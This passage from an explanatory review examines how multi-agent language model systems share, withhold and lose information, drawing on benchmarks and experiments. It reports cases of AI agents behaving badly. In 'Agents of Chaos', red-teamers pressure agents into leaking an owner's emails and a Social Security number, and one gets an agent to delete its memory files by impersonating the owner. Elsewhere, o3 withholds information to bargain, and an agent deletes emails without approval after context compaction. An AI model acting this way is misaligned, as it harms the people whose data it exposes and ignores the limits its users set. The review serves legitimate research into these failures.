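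With requests automated, o3-mini still answered 76.5% of them, according to the appendix. The collapse in output suggests a larger drop, but tasks need several pieces at once. If four pieces must come from others and each arrives with probability 0.765, all four arrive with probability 0.765⁴, or about 0.34. The software repeats its requests, so some of the missing pieces should arrive later. o3-mini also submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which it held every piece, down from 95.4%. Withholding cannot explain this, because an agent that leaves a ready task unsubmitted gives up its own revenue. The condition therefore doesn't isolate cooperation, since the agents still had to submit their own tasks.

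o3-mini's notes point the same way. Only 0.1% of them contain the language of withholding or bargaining, and in the runs that supplied those notes its teams finished just 27 tasks on average. The teams were failing badly, and their agents wrote almost nothing about holding anything back.

An overload of requests would explain these results better. Each round, the software asks every listed holder for every missing piece, so each agent has more requests to handle before it gets to its own tasks. When software answered the requests instead of the agents, o3-mini reached 92.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the same automatic requests almost perfectly, so a stronger model could manage the load. The experiment did not test this explanation directly by varying only the number of requests per turn.

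The size of the puzzle is uncertain because the paper gives two baseline response rates for o3-mini in what should be the same condition. One is 94.6%, and the other, from an appendix comparison of short and long runs, is 70.5%. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini answered no fewer requests after automation than before.

The appendix also reports a test with 20 agents, but its figures are unreliable. Yadav and colleagues conclude from the test that agents struggle to process requests in larger groups, which would support the overload explanation. The reported share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted falls from 95.4% with ten agents to 46.8% with 20, but the second figure is completed tasks divided by 400, the rough ceiling for 20 agents. The same calculation for ten agents gives 51.4%, so there was little decline. For all eight models and the scripted policy, the response rate with 20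 agents is also 0.85 times the rate with ten, which is very unlikely if the rates were measured separately.

The evidence of withholding is strongest for o3, which ignored many requests, wrote about bargaining and responded to a reward. But it also left more than half of its ready tasks unsubmitted at baseline, so withholding was only part of its problem. GPT-5 mini answered fewer than half of the requests it received but wrote about withholding much less often than o3, so the evidence there is less clear. Overload is the better explanation for o3-mini.

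All eight models date from 2025, and every group consisted of copies of one model. In a mixed group, a bargaining agent might collect pieces from generous teammates and give nothing back, or it might draw them into bargaining too. Yadav and colleagues expect worse problems in real deployments, where sharing takes time and tokens. They may be right, but most deployed agents don't see a table of individual earnings, and an orchestrator often tells them exactly what to report.

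### When finding the information has a cost

An agent often has to do some work before it has anything to share. Suppose that looking up a fact lowers one agent's payoff by *c* and raises another's by *b*. The team gains *b* − *c*, so the first agent should do the lookup whenever *b* is larger than *c*, but doing so always lowers its own payoff. Economists call this moral hazard, and government agencies that hoard intelligence face a related incentive when the benefit of sharing goes to somebody else.

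*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests this with the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, in which one agent pays to acquire information that only the other agent needs. The game records separately whether the first agent acquires the information, whether it passes it on, whether the second agent uses it, and how well the team performs. Separate measurements would have helped explain o3-mini's low scores, which reflected both unanswered requests and unsubmitted tasks.

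Newer models appear fairly cooperative in standard games, but these games do not involve passing on facts. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time (plus or minus about eight points) across ten games, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 70.9% of the time. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four models, including Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Players in these games only have to choose a cooperative move, whereas an agent sharing a fact must also notice that someone else needs it.

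*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) proposes CoSIR, a method that trains agents to share, request and use information, which is the kind of training Yan thought Cognition's agents lacked. A team has to choose the best of several options from a table of ratings, but each agent starts with only some of the ratings. An agent that knows Option A's safety rating can volunteer it, or an agent that lacks it can ask. Training scores both the messages and each agent's private answer, which includes totals calculated from the ratings available to it. If an agent received a rating and left it out, the total will be wrong. Agents' communication and use of information are easy to check with a table of numbers, but most work has no such table, and judging which facts a colleague needed is much harder.

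### Agents that serve different people

So far the agents have all worked for one group. When they serve different principals (the people or organisations they act for), withholding information can be the right choice, as when the airline's agent withheld its lowest fare.

Sharing more information can also make the group's result worse. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much identical agents could observe in six games. More information went with lower group welfare in every game with free-riding or congestion, but never in games where the agents' individual behaviour broadly suited the group's goal. For instance, if ten delivery agents all learn that one road is clear, they may all take it and block it. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested ten frontier models in trading, bargaining and auctions, and found that the effect of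 more detailed disclosure depended heavily on the model. A disclosure rule that works with one model may therefore need retesting after an upgrade.

An agent sometimes has a duty to withhold information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that information given in one setting carries rules about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist but not to an employer. *Capable but Careless* (2026) applies the theory to agents that operate ordinary computer applications. In its scenarios, the agent must include some facts and leave out others within the same task, so it fails if it discloses everything or nothing.

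Agents have difficulty sharing what a task needs while keeping the rest private, because both pass through the same messages. Reid and colleagues report that agents told to keep something private routinely disclose it while doing something useful, such as passing on a third party's availability or justifying a decision. Leaks can also build up over several exchanges. A calendar agent that declines one Tuesday reveals very little, but if it declines every Tuesday for two months, the other side may guess that its user is having medical treatment, even though no message mentioned it. A filter that checks each message separately would miss this pattern.

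### Disclosure to the wrong person

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues invited 20 AI researchers to try to make a group of agents misbehave over two weeks. The agents had email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also message it.

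Ash, one of the Kimi agents, disclosed its owner's emails after a researcher accused it of a privacy violation and said that time was running out. The researcher asked for a table of all recent messages, saying it would be quicker to filter a list himself. Ash sent him the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine unrelated ones.

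Another Kimi agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox in which the experimenters had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number. A rule that blocks requests containing the words "Social Security number" would fail the same way. To prevent the leak, the agent has to check what it is about to send and who will receive it.

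The agents also leaked information while trying to be careful. Doug, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but disclosed the owner's private email address while refusing. Ash promised a researcher that it would reply only by email, then posted about her secret in a public Discord channel.

Shapira and colleagues attribute such failures partly to the lack of a stakeholder model, a consistent representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. The agents tended to satisfy whoever wrote most urgently or most recently. A language model also receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as text in the same context window, and cannot tell for certain which has authority.

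Even an agent with perfect disclosure rules would need to know whom it was talking to. When a researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash checked the underlying user ID and refused his requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, and this time Ash accepted him as the owner and deleted its own memory files on his instruction. Ash's earlier detection of the false name had no effect because the new conversation did not include the previous one, which was an information-sharing failure within a single agent.

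These agents shared information freely with one another. When prompted, Doug taught the other Claude agent, Mira, how to download research papers, and they worked out together why the instructions failed on Mira's machine. Later, Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them and warned Mira without being asked. Mira then stopped complying. But this openness can also spread harmful instructions. Ash stored a link to a set of rules that an outsider could edit, and shared the link with another agent without being asked.

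These cases show that such failures can happen but give little evidence of how often they do. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, had many attempts, and did not try to estimate rates. The setup was also early and unreliable, and both large email disclosures came from Kimi agents.

Newer benchmarks test disclosure more systematically. In *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), several users share one system of agents, and each piece of information is labelled by whether it is appropriate for the task and which users may see it. The second label matters because a fact can be relevant to a task but off limits to the person who requested it. The benchmark also checks shared memory and messages between agents for leaks that may never appear in the final answer. *Loose Lips* (2026) examines conversations between agents that contain both necessary and private items, and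 varies the prompt, the model family and the number of turns.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) proposes that an agent work out which information will go to whom while it is planning its actions, earlier than a filter on outgoing messages would act. Under this approach, Jarvis would check whether the person asking was entitled to the mailbox's contents before opening the email. The check would still depend on Jarvis correctly identifying that person.

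## Why do groups of agents miss what only one of them knows?

A group of agents can miss a decisive fact even when every member is willing to share information. An agent often can't tell which of its facts the others lack, so the discussion stays on the facts they all have, and the group may settle on an answer before anyone mentions the decisive one. Psychologists have studied the same mistake in human groups since the 1980s. In HiddenBench, a test built for AI agents, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts.

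### Hidden profiles in human groups

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a hidden profile. The facts that everyone holds favour a wrong answer, but each member also holds facts that nobody else has, and pooling these shows the right answer. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the design. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates it with three people choosing between two candidates, A and B. All three know the same three points in B's favour and the same one in A's favour, and each also knows a point for A that the others don't. Every member therefore sees B ahead by three to two, while the group has four points for A and three for B. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose A, but groups with divided information did much worse.

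Stasser and Titus explain the failure with a biased sampling model, in which discussion favours facts that members hold in common and facts that support what they already prefer. The arithmetic of the first bias is simple. If each member mentions any given fact they know with probability *p*, a fact that *n* members know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3 and four members, a fact that all of them know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. This happens even if nobody hides anything. The second bias worsens the problem because the shared facts have already led most members to prefer the wrong option.

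In a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups discussed far more shared than unshared information and were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Extra talk about shared facts does not seem to help. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Only the amount of unshared information the groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

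AI agents may fail at the same task for different reasons than people do. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), which adapts this research to AI agents, cautions against concluding that the agents share a human bias.

### An evacuation that no agent can plan alone

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village that has to evacuate during heavy rain. They can send people over a bridge to West City, through a tunnel to East Town, or up to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails.

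All four agents know these three routes. They also know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, that the school on North Hill is usable but lacks privacy, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Based on these seven facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't.

| Agent | Fact that only this agent has | Why it isn't enough alone |
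|---|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. | People can still cross. |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute. | The river may have room for the water. |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading to the tunnel. | This suggests that the tunnel is open. |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. | The truck could be anywhere. |

Agents 1 and 2 hold facts that together show the bridge is about to flood, which rules out West City. Agents 3 and 4 hold facts that together show the fire is at the tunnel, which rules out East Town. That leaves North Hill, by the driveway. If only three of the four agents share their facts, the group can rule out only one of the two wrong answers. A single shared fact may even mislead the group, since hearing that a truck is heading to the tunnel sounds like a reason to go there.

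The agents vote, discuss by taking turns to write one or two sentences, and vote again. Accuracy is the share of agents that vote for the right option. Li and colleagues first ran this task and two others with GPT-4.1 agents and with 96 people, who chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes.

| Condition | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Divided facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Divided facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
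| All the facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 chose better than people when given all the facts, but was worse at pooling facts that were divided among a group. Discussion closed about 54% of the performance gap between divided and full information for people, and about 31% for GPT-4.1.

The first votes may explain part of this difference. If each person independently has a 12.5% chance of choosing correctly, a group of four has a 41% chance (1 − 0.875⁴) of including at least one person who does. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives 3%. Many human groups probably started with somebody who could argue for the right answer, while the GPT-4.1 groups almost never did. Four copies of one model that read nearly the same facts are likely to make the same mistake.

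### Results for 15 models

Most of the 65 tasks come from GPT-4.1, which wrote 200 candidates to a template. In each candidate, an agent's own fact must leave the wrong answer looking best, and the right answer must become uncertain if any private fact is missing. GPT-4.1 agents then voted on each candidate without discussion, in ten sessions where every agent had all the facts and ten where the facts were divided among them. Li and colleagues kept a task if at least 80% of votes were right with all the facts and at most 20% were right with divided facts. This left 57 tasks, and they added three of their own and five from earlier studies of people.

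The 15 models tested came from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, and none was newer than 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion, 31 points below its score when given all the facts. The gap was largest for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, at 75 points. Groups of GPT-5 nano scored no higher after discussion than before. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

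### Why the agents agree too early

According to Li and colleagues, the agents do not consider what others might know but have not yet said. They converge on the option the shared facts support, and once they agree, they have no obvious reason to keep looking. This differs from the previous section's experiment, where some agents bargained over information, because here all the agents gain from the right answer.

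The best evidence for this explanation is a test in which every agent had to disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. The transcripts also support the explanation. Stronger models noticed when a fact was new, as in "Your point about the dam is new to me", and asked for more. Learning one new fact from another agent is a good reason to suspect there are others. Weaker models agreed with the first proposal.

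Li and colleagues also tested other changes, mostly with GPT-4.1 on only three tasks. Longer discussions did not solve the problem. Accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. The researchers suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are 3 to 10 percentage points, so the drop between 15 and 20 rounds may be due to chance.

Prompts about information helped more than prompts about cooperation. Asking the agents to be cooperative left accuracy at 20–24%, and asking them to reason step by step gave 22.2%. Telling them that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%, which is double the baseline but well below the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 reached with all the facts.

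Larger groups generally did worse. GPT-4.1's accuracy after discussion was 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven. However, groups of six did better than groups of five, and each size above four had only five tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that adding agents makes the failure worse. But each extra agent brings another private fact that the group needs, so accuracy could fall steeply even if each agent communicated just as well in the larger group. For example, if each private fact independently has a 75% chance of coming up, all of them come up 42% of the time with three agents and 13% with seven.

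Having one agent argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6% on the same three tasks. The Gemini groups were already finding the answer in most cases, and the dissenter probably hindered them. In human groups, *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than free discussion, but also to more personal conflict.

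### A more structured discussion

A short protocol did much better than most of the prompts. In each of two exchange rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. The protocol does not tell the agents that their information differs. Li and colleagues also tested adding a "secretary", an agent that summarises the others' discussion after each round.

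| Condition, on the same 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Full disclosure in the first round | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also improved from 4.3% to 74.3% with the protocol. For GPT-4.1, the secretary helped much less, presumably because it could only summarise facts that somebody had already mentioned.

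The real gains are probably smaller than these. With free discussion, GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on all 65, far above their baselines in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is hard to attribute to an unlucky choice of 18 tasks. Measured against the higher scores, the protocol's gains would be about 48 points for GPT-4.1 and 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, still large for three rounds of discussion.

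### Does HiddenBench exaggerate the problem?

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and its own mistakes decided which ones stayed, but this is a less serious problem than it sounds. The filter used only votes cast before any discussion, so it did not select tasks on which GPT-4.1 groups communicated badly. The other models also scored only 8% to 22% before discussion when the facts were divided among agents, so GPT-4.1 is not the only model the tasks mislead.

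The selection limits what the benchmark represents, because the shared facts point to the wrong answer in every task. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose correctly 91.3% of the time when it saw only the private facts and 5.6% when it saw only the shared ones. A group could therefore do very well on HiddenBench by ignoring everything its members have in common, which would be a bad rule for most work. The 30.1% figure describes how groups handle misleading shared facts, not how often they face them.

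The other objection is that nobody tells the agents that their information differs. Each agent in the evacuation task receives eight facts in random order and has no way of knowing which one is new to the others. It also has to keep each message to a sentence or two, so it would need several turns to list them all. The setup is therefore part of the reason an agent fails to mention the fire. Telling the agents that their information differs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 13 points, so not knowing this explains some of the failure but not most of it, at least for one model on three tasks.

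Real agents often have better clues about what other agents know. A calendar agent can infer from its role that the payment agent has not read the calendar, and the agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment had a directory of who held what. But agents don't always use these clues. Yan reported that a Devin agent managing others tended to act as if they shared its context. Some newer tests remove the ambiguity about which information is shared. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), the agents sit on a hiring panel, and their prompts separate a shared briefing from private notes.

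### A controller for the discussion

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, add a controller that directs the discussion but does not answer the question itself. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each option. The controller uses these reports, along with ratings of the latest message, to track the group's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the discussion, and whether the message added evidence or repeated old material. It also calculates a score for premature agreement,

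P = p(1 − G),

where *p* is the group's average belief in the leading option and *G* rates the new evidence in the latest message from 0 to 1. The score applies only early in the discussion, when *p* is above 0.70 and *G* is below 0.30, and is otherwise zero. If the group is 90% sure of East Town after a message with almost no new evidence (*G* = 0.1), the score is 0.81.

The controller then chooses a request. It sends requests for evidence against the leading option, or for an explanation of a disagreement, to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's. It sends requests for a new fact or a short piece of evidence to the agent that has spoken least, assuming that this agent is the most likely to have something left to say. In the evacuation, if agent 4 stayed silent, it would soon receive such a request and have to mention the fire.

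Babu and colleagues tested a controller on HiddenBench with 12 open models. The best version, which follows fixed rules, averaged 83%, compared with 26% for agents that simply took turns. It also averaged 13 points more than agents that had all the facts, but that comparison favours the controller because the fully informed agents answered without several rounds of messages. The tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, which scored 43.1% when its agents took turns, 95.4% with all the facts and 100% with the controller. So newer models can still have the problem, and it can still be fixed.

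The controller's share of the improvement is less clear. Consilience's prompts label an agent's private facts as "visible only to you" and tell it to share relevant evidence, whereas HiddenBench's original prompts do neither. If the turn-taking baseline used the original prompts, part of the gain comes from the labels. The details of the steering also seem to matter little. The four versions of the controller averaged between 77% and 83%, and choosing speakers in a fixed rotation worked almost as well as choosing them by the rules above. All the versions keep asking agents for evidence.

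Consilience also includes a statistical check on the controller's choices. It tries every available request from the same point in the discussion, scores the results, and replaces the controller's choice if that choice scores too far below the best. A method called conformal prediction sets the cutoff so that the controller's choice passes with at least a chosen probability. This guarantee applies only to the score, which rates the state of the discussion, and Babu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't ensure a correct answer. The check also does little to improve accuracy, since the rule-based controller averaged about 82% without it on the same 12 models.

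Similar steering changes what people share. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups without a facilitator disclosed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate, while those with a language model facilitating the whole group disclosed 2.3. But more disclosure may not be enough, since Imel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a facilitator increased sharing without improving the decision.

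### When the private facts are the misleading ones

HiddenBench rewards any method that favours rare facts. To test whether such methods work more generally, Imel and colleagues created CrossProfile, which varies who holds the useful facts and who holds the misleading ones. In one of its 60 scenarios, a hospital has to choose a scanner supplier based on price, electrical safety and repair times. Five facts support the right supplier, three true but misleading facts favour a rival, and four are irrelevant. If each favourable fact counts as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, the right supplier scores 2 and the others score 0. Each of the three kinds of fact can be known to all four agents or split among them, which gives 2³ = 8 versions of every scenario and 480 tasks in all.

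The agents state all their facts. A program then cuts the discussion down to a short memory, and a model that sees only this memory makes the decision. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B when the memory had room for roughly 60% of the material. In the first two columns of results, the irrelevant facts are private.

| What the memory keeps first | Useful facts private, misleading facts shared | Useful facts shared, misleading facts private | Average of all eight versions |
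|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that the fewest agents stated | 96.7% | 22.2% | 64.0% |
| Facts in order of first mention | 26.1% | 96.1% | 61.0% |
| Facts relevant to the criteria | 74.4% | 67.2% | 72.6% |
| Random facts | 53.9% | 76.1% | 64.5% |

Keeping the rarest facts works very well in a classic hidden profile but fails when the misleading facts are the rare ones. On average, it is no better than choosing at random. Keeping relevant facts is safer, but it also keeps the misleading ones, because a rival's perfect safety record is relevant too. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much newer model, showed the same pattern.

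The deciding model made errors even when the memory contained every fact. Each line began with the names of the agents who had stated the fact, and the model gave more weight to facts with four names than to facts with one. But the experimenters had given the shared facts to all four agents, so four names did not mean four independent confirmations. In the classic hidden profile, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%. When the useful facts were the shared ones, however, removing the names lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.6 points.

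Imel and colleagues also let agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely for two rounds. A DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model that read the whole discussion chose correctly 25.6% of the time, compared with 35.9% when it had no notes and 89.7% when it had every fact. The agents had stated only 1.7% of their private facts in full. This count comes from matching text, so it misses paraphrases, but the model's low accuracy suggests that the useful facts rarely came up in any form. The model ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

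Summarising cannot recover a fact that no agent mentioned, so the agents need to say more. Imel and colleagues told agents to state the concrete observations they had received before recommending an option. This raised the accuracy of a model reading the full discussion from 30.8% to 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but made no clear difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

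## What is lost when knowledge is put into a message?

A message between agents can be true and still leave out what the recipient's decision depends on. In one experiment, combining agents' correct probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the underlying facts was right in all 60. Summaries also tend to keep the task description but drop the conditions attached to it, and the loss grows when each summary is based on the last one. Strong models can copy a list of facts through six handoffs almost perfectly, so the main risk is shortening a message rather than passing it on.

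### Two correct reports that settle nothing

Chu and Shen give the example of an order for a part with one of two connector types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, and the delivery doesn't depend on the order. Each agent therefore correctly puts the chance that the delivery matches the order at 50%, whichever type it saw, and a third agent that receives both estimates learns nothing from them. If the customer ordered type A and type B arrived, the two agents could send "A" and "B" instead, and the third would know that the delivery is wrong.

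The reports lack what Chu and Shen call sufficiency, and more accurate senders would not help. To measure how much a report leaves out, they score predictions by logarithmic loss. A prediction that gave probability *q* to what actually happened costs −ln *q*. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, 50% costs ln 2 (about 0.693), and a confident mistake costs far more. The reporting loss is then

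Δ = R(P) − R(U) = I(Y; U | S, P).

Y is the outcome to predict, in this case whether the connectors match. U is all the agents' private evidence, S is the information they share, and P is the set of probabilities they report, assuming each is exactly right. R(P) is the lowest average loss achievable from the shared information and the reports, and R(U) is the lowest achievable from the shared information and the evidence. The last term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the evidence would still reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already had S and P, so the reports are as useful as the evidence if it is zero.

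With the connectors, the reports leave the chance of a match at one half, so

R(P) = −½ ln ½ − ½ ln ½ = ln 2.

The two types determine the answer, so R(U) = 0 and Δ = ln 2, which is one bit. A yes-or-no question with even odds has only one bit of uncertainty, so the reports lose all the information about the answer.

### When a probability is enough

Probabilities are sufficient when each agent's evidence bears on the outcome separately. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, three agents each read a sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all three also see the result of a shared inspection. Given the machine's true state, an error in one sensor makes an error in another no more likely. A program can then combine the reports by multiplying their odds, as long as it counts the inspection only once:

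joint odds = (O₁ × O₂ × O₃) / O²,

where O₁, O₂ and O₃ are the odds of a fault that the agents report and O is the odds from the inspection alone. Suppose the inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 and every sensor indicates a fault. Each agent multiplies 3 by 0.7/0.3 and reports 7 to 1. The product, 343 to 1, counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3² gives about 38 to 1, or 97.4%, which is exactly what the raw readings imply.

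By contrast, nobody can tell whether a connector type matches without comparing it with the other type. The same was true in the HiddenBench evacuation, where the truck heading for the tunnel meant little without the news of the fire.

Chu and Shen tested a fuller version of the connector task with three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. The order and the product each specify a connector, a capacity and a temperature rating, and the delivery is correct only if the connectors match and the product's ratings meet the order's requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60 with each model, about what an agent would score by always answering "incompatible", because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible. When a fixed rule forwarded the specifications themselves, each model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported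 exactly the right probabilities, so the format caused all their errors.

In nine further settings, Chu and Shen varied how much of the evidence was useful only in combination. For Qwen3.5-27B, the measured penalty for exchanging probabilities stayed within 0.020 of the calculated reporting loss. The 9B model's results differed more from the calculated loss because it misjudged some probabilities and misread some of the evidence. Developers could in principle use the formula to reject a reporting format before building it, but they would need the probabilities, which they rarely know outside a designed task.

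### Asking before answering

A sender that doesn't know the recipient's question has to include answers to all the questions the recipient might ask. In Chu and Shen's look-up task, one agent has a repair manual with a yes-or-no decision for each of K error codes, and another agent has the code that came up. If the first agent must send its message without knowing the code, it needs a number of bits roughly proportional to K to be reliable. If the second agent sends the code first, the code takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one more. Sending the code first therefore reduces the total from about 64 bits to seven for a manual with 64 codes, and from about 1,024 bits to 11 for one with 1,024 codes.

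Under a limit of 64 tokens per case, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the question came first and 74 when it did not. A message in the chosen format had room for only seven rows of the manual. The required row was among them in 29 cases, so the models had to guess in the other 71.

The advantage depends on how much room the full table needs. When the limit rose to 1,024 tokens, the whole manual fitted, and both models got all 100 right without a question. A more compact format had the same effect. The manuals of up to 64 codes fitted within 64 tokens when written in hexadecimal digits, each standing for four yes-or-no entries, and Qwen3.5-27B answered all 50 sampled cases correctly.

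Compact messages can be hard to read, though. A manual of 1,024 codes in hexadecimal fitted within 256 tokens, but Qwen3.5-27B answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It had everything it needed, so this was a failure of utilisation. With eight times as many tokens for reasoning, the same model got all 25 right from the same messages. Asking first also gave 25 out of 25 and added only 28 tokens to the context window, compared with 244 for the full table, but it took three model calls instead of one and used about eight times as much computation as the original reading of the table.

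The question-first method also depends on the agent sending its question. Gemma left the error code out of 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message, and scored 35 with the method and 37 without it. It answered correctly in all 16 exchanges where both the code and the right row arrived. Qwen3.5-9B omitted the code much less often, but when the code was missing, the final reader rarely expressed doubt and stated 17 of its 18 wrong answers with complete certainty.

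A tight length limit can also make agents omit facts. In the connector task, Qwen3.5-27B agents that took turns got 53 of 60 right. The first speaker was given a share of the limit and advised to send at most two facts, although three mattered. The temperature requirement was missing from 40 of the 60 conversations. When the agents chose their facts independently and each had a larger allowance, they got all 60 right.

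All these tasks are synthetic, and a program copied the facts into messages so that senders couldn't distort them. The scores may not carry over to larger models that write their own messages. The mathematical limits still apply, because no model can recover two connector types from two reports of 50%.

### Copying a message many times

When information passes through several agents, small errors can build up, as in the game of telephone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. When Llama-3.1-8B translated the item to and from Thai, it was a bus that had been fined by the tenth round. By the hundredth, a small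 car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

When models translated a text repeatedly, going through French distorted it much less than going through Thai. In a chain that ran through French, Thai, Chinese and German, the original text supported only about 5% of the claims left after ten rounds (50 translations). Stricter instructions slowed the decline in accuracy, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choice less random. With almost no randomness, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds of an English–French chain and then held steady.

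Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, used a task closer to a handoff. Each brief contained 12 invented facts, such as a quantity, a deadline or who was responsible for a job. Six agents in turn rewrote the whole brief, each seeing only the previous agent's version. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five formats, from free prose to JSON, a format with named fields. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, preserved 61% to 82%. When simply told to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes verbatim, the strong model preserved all the facts and used about a quarter fewer tokens than with JSON.

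Accurate copying also preserves errors. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway through the chain, the small model carried the wrong name to the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing in the brief could have exposed the mistake.

The two studies differ in task as well as in model size and number of steps. Translation requires a model to rewrite everything, whereas Zeng's agents only had to reproduce a list. Neither study asked agents to decide what to leave out, as most summaries require.

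### What summaries leave out

When an agent's history nears the limit of its context window, software usually has a model summarise the history and continue from the summary. This is called context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything compaction discards no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. The agent can recover that information only if a copy exists elsewhere.

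*KVMem* (2026) argues that no summary can preserve the answer to every later question, because two different histories can produce the same summary. Any question whose answer depends on the difference between them can't be answered from the summary alone. For example, two travellers' diaries might both be summarised as "free from 14 to 18 April", although one also records that the traveller's passport expires in March. An agent that has only the summary cannot tell which traveller may fly. As in the look-up task, the summary is written before the question is known.

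According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), compression discards exact values, exceptions and fine distinctions first. For example, a summary might record that the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but omit the measurements of how well it works against each.

Summaries also lose instructions about how to do a task. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails to delete but to delete none until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent, which ran on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a message told it only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and the summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In one session, the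 summary had also redefined the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, which might explain why a reminder was not always enough.

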